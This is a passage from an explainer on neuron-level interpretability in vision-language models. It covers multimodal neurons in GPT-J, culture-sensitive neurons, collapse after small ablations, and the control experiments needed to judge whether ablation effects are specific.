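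The translation from image to words must happen inside GPT-J, not in the linear layer. Schwettmann and colleagues looked up the vocabulary tokens closest to each converted patch and used CLIP to score how well they fit the image. These tokens averaged 19.17, about the same as tokens closest to random vectors (19.22) and lower than GPT-J's captions (23.62).

To find neurons involved in it, they took the first noun $c$ in the caption and its score $y_c$. For neuron $k$ at image patch $p$, they computed

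$$g_{k,c} = z_{k,p}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_{k,p}},$$

where $z_{k,p}$ is the neuron's value before the non-linearity. The GELU of zero is zero, so this variant of activation × gradient also estimates the effect of zero-ablation, here at a single patch. They computed it for all 458,752 MLP neurons in GPT-J.

Schwettmann and colleagues then used the logit lens to list the tokens that each neuron's output weights promote most. For unit 2019 in layer 14, which responds to horses, the top tokens include "horses", "racing" and "ponies". They call such units multimodal neurons, a name also used for the CLIP neurons that respond to both pictures and writing.

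About half of the 100 highest-scoring neurons per image had readable lists, meaning at least seven of the top ten tokens were English words of three or more letters. These lists fitted their images better than lists paired with random images did (CLIP scores of 23.43 versus 21.74). The neurons' activations also outlined all 12 kinds of object tested better than the activations of random neurons in the same layers did.

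These neurons tend to respond to the same thing that they promote in the output, unlike the language-model feature that was active on business texts and promoted words about war. But the selection favours such neurons, because a neuron gets a high score only if it is active on the image and also raises the score of the noun that describes the image. The result therefore doesn't show how common this agreement is across all of GPT-J's neurons.

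### What removing these neurons does to a caption

For every image, Schwettmann and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring neurons in order. Removing 6,400 of them, or 1.4% of the total, lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers left it largely unchanged. They also let the altered model write new captions:

| Original caption | 100 neurons removed | 800 removed | 6,400 removed |
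|---|---|---|---|
| a dog with a cat | a lion and a zebra | a tiger and a tiger | a tiger |
| a man surfing on a wave | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man in a kayak | a girl in the water |
| the facade of the cathedral | the facade of the church | the exterior of the church | the exterior |
| a cake with a message written on it | unchanged | a cake | the day |

The captions stay grammatical, and most keep some connection to the image, so the model has not collapsed. Removing 6,400 random neurons changed only the cathedral caption, which became "the facade".

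However, the captions also become shorter and vaguer. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damage to the MLP layers of language models makes their output vague, short or formulaic even with no image involved, so "the exterior" could be a result of such damage. Replacing a dog with a tiger looks more like the loss of a particular concept, but it isn't proof. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that perturbing a model's parameters reproduced all seven kinds of response that clinicians distinguish when stroke patients name pictures, and such classifications normally include naming a related object.

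Schwettmann and colleagues also chose and tested the neurons on the same image and noun. The scores predicted the effect of ablation for that image, but the experiment doesn't show whether removing the neurons would change the caption for a different image of a dog or leave the caption for an image of a train unchanged. At least one of the neurons seems to have a more general role. Its leading tokens are fragments such as "lihood", yet it is among the highest-scoring neurons for five of the seven images for which the paper gives full lists.

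### Culture-sensitive neurons

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, tested neurons on new questions and on other concepts. They used multiple-choice questions about photographs, each tagged with a country and a language. They pooled the Indian questions into one group, the Indonesian questions into another and the Spanish-language questions into a third, which left 25 cultural groups in total. All questions were in English, which reduced the risk of finding neurons for a language instead of a culture. They selected neurons using 5,178 questions and measured the effect of removing those neurons on a separate 5,196.

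They studied the language-model part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. For every MLP neuron $n$ and group $c$, they recorded the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation was positive, $P_n^{(c)}$, using only questions that the model answered correctly. Their own selection method, ConAct, assigns a neuron to the group with the highest share and scores it by the lead over the runner-up:

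$$s_n = P_n^{(1)} - P_n^{(2)}.$$

Two of the methods they compared it with are LAP, which ranks neurons by the share itself, and MAD, which uses the distance from the average over all groups. Two invented neurons show the difference, with scores for Japan in percentage points:

| | Active on Japan | Active on South Korea | Active on each other group | LAP | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
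| Neuron A | 30% | 10% | 10% | 30 | 19 | 20 |
| Neuron B | 60% | 58% | 10% | 60 | 46 | 2 |

LAP and MAD rank neuron B above neuron A for Japan, although removing B would probably affect questions about South Korea as much as questions about Japan. ConAct ranks A higher. A fourth method, LAPE, selects neurons whose activity is concentrated in few groups, and it would also rank B higher.

Zhao and colleagues used each method to select 1% of the neurons for every group and set them to zero. As a control, they zeroed a random 1%, which changed accuracy by about one point or less and altered 5% to 7% of the answers. Some results for the selected neurons, averaged over the groups, were as follows:

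| Model and method | Accuracy on the target group | Accuracy on other groups | Answers changed, target group | Answers changed, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, ConAct | −5.5 points | −0.6 | 12.6% | 4.3% |
| Pangea, ConAct | −4.3 | −0.7 | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| LLaVA, ConAct | −1.4 | −0.6 | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA, LAPE | −4.4 | −4.4 | 11.4% | 11.3% |

In Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, a label based on what activates the neurons predicted which questions the model would answer less accurately. In LLaVA, the group-specific effect was weak. A random control is not enough, as the last row shows. The neurons selected with LAPE lowered LLaVA's accuracy far more than random neurons, which lowered it by only 0.5 points, but they lowered it equally for every group. Without the results for other groups, they would have looked like LLaVA's best culture-sensitive neurons.

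Many answers can also change while accuracy stays nearly the same. Removing the neurons that LAP selected in Qwen2.5-VL raised accuracy by about one point but changed 17% of the answers, whichever group the neurons came from.

Zhao and colleagues prompted the models to reply with only the text of the correct option, and counted a reply with no recognisable option as wrong. A formatting failure would therefore look like lost knowledge. They report that the altered models generally still followed this format, though they give no rate. A general formatting failure would also have lowered accuracy on the other groups, which hardly fell with ConAct.

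The effects are modest. Qwen2.5-VL answered about 64% of the test questions correctly before any ablation, so it still answered most questions about the target group correctly afterwards. With 100 to 200 test questions in most groups, a loss of 5.5 points means roughly 6 to 11 more wrong answers.

The labels were also less predictive for narrower groups. Removing Qwen2.5-VL's neurons for the Mexican questions lowered accuracy on those questions by 6.8 points, but removing its neurons for the Marathi questions from India raised accuracy on those by 4 points. That gain is four answers out of 101 and could easily be chance.

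It is also unclear how much these neurons respond to the photographs, because Zhao and colleagues recorded activity on image and question tokens together. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) studied an earlier model, Qwen-VL, and found an overlap of only about 0.3 between the neurons that matter when text mentions something and those that matter when an image shows it.

### Collapse after removing five neurons

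Much smaller ablations can do much more damage. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ranked neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B by their activation when the model began to describe a picture. For InstructBLIP, they ranked neurons by activation multiplied by the size of the gradient. They ranked the neurons using 300 images from each of ten categories, such as dogs, cars and cups. They then removed neurons in order of rank while the model described 100 other images from the same category.

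They tracked two measures. One is CLIP's score for how well the description fits the image. The other is perplexity, which for a text of $L$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p_j\right),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of one half per token, and higher values mean that the model finds the text less likely. The results for dogs were:

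| Neurons removed | Perplexity, before and after | Image–text score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in LLaVA's language model | 2.20 → 8,820 | 30.35 → undefined |
| 3,100 in InstructBLIP's language model | 1.75 → 138 | 31.44 → 20.02 |
| 70 in InstructBLIP's Q-Former (0.76%) | 1.75 → 4.40 | 31.44 → 21.90 |

The first score is undefined because LLaVA produced no text. Removing the same number of random neurons from the language model had a negligible effect. The five neurons are not specific to dogs, since removing them caused the collapse for all ten categories and the model also failed on inputs without an image. A researcher who had tested only dog pictures could have mistaken them for dog neurons.

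After Q-Former neurons were removed, by contrast, the model still wrote fluently but its descriptions no longer fit the image, which Lu and colleagues call a perceptual failure. For the ten categories, this happened after removing between 30 and 150 neurons, and perplexity rose far less, to between 2.3 and 2.8 times its original value.

Even the rise in perplexity may come from the model no longer recognizing the dog. The paper describes perplexity as a check on whether the altered model still follows the original model's wording. In a ten-token description, a fall in the probability of "dog" from 57% to 0.01% would alone raise the perplexity from 1.75 to about 4.2.

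The image–text score fell to about 20 when InstructBLIP lost the ability to write and to about 22 when it could still write but had lost the image, so the score can't distinguish the two kinds of failure.

The Q-Former result also doesn't show that the 70 neurons are specific to dogs. Lu and colleagues tested each set of neurons only on the category used to select it, so removing these 70 might make the model equally unable to describe cars. They removed neurons until the score fell to about 22, which they treat as the level of a random pairing of image and text. The 30% drop therefore follows largely from this stopping rule, and the number of neurons needed to reach it is more informative. A model that had lost only the concept of a dog would probably score above 22, because it could still mention an animal or the background.

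The Q-Former may simply be a bottleneck for all visual information. Causing the same failure in LLaVA's projector required removing 61% to 97% of its neurons.

### Random sets and better controls

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) gives another example of neurons that matter far more than random ones but whose effects aren't specific. Removing the neurons that Intern2.5-VL-4B shares with a related language model lowered its score on a science test from 97.4 to 0, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it to 63.4. Its scores on every other benchmark also fell to zero. If the science test is multiple-choice, as its name suggests, guessing would score above zero, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

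A random set is also a weak comparison if most of its neurons are inactive on the test images, because setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), which studies collapse in text-only models, therefore adds stricter comparisons. It removes equal numbers of random neurons within each type of module and, separately, neurons with unusually large weights, but neither removal reproduces the collapse. Zhao and colleagues' results for other groups are a similar control, because those neurons were selected by the same method and are probably about as active.

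Another control is to ask the model a different question about the same input. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) does this with models that take speech as input and judge whether the speaker is cognitively impaired. Removing a selected 0.5% of the MLP neurons in the language-model part changed the odds of a judgement by a factor of 5 to 13 in the four strongest cases. Removing random sets matched in size and layer changed them by a factor of less than 1.2 on average. Removing the selected neurons had no effect on the models' judgements of the speaker's gender, which a general loss of the ability to process speech or language would also have disturbed. Removing neurons selected for gender strongly affected those judgements.

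*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of this kind with images. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B so that units with similar responses lie close together on a simulated sheet. They identified units in the image encoder that are more active on videos of faces than on videos of objects. Suppressing the top 10% of these units reduced face identification almost to zero but had little effect on identification of bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects left face identification almost intact.

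Here the units were labelled first, and the label predicted both what would be lost and what would survive. When AlKhamissi and colleagues drove 15% of the face-responsive units towards "face", this was also enough to make the model report a face for nearly every input. The same intervention worked much less well for bodies, scenes and objects, and they chose faces as the clearest case. Each unit is a trained mixture of the values that pass between layers, not an MLP neuron in the usual sense.

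All of these experiments remove groups of units, and the evidence for single units is mostly anecdotal. In one example from *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026), a model described a fork that was not in the picture. Suppressing one unit that responds to utensils removed the fork from the description, and the model then correctly answered "no" when asked about the fork. The test also needs pictures that contain a fork, because a model that could no longer recognise forks, or that answered "no" to everything, would have passed too.
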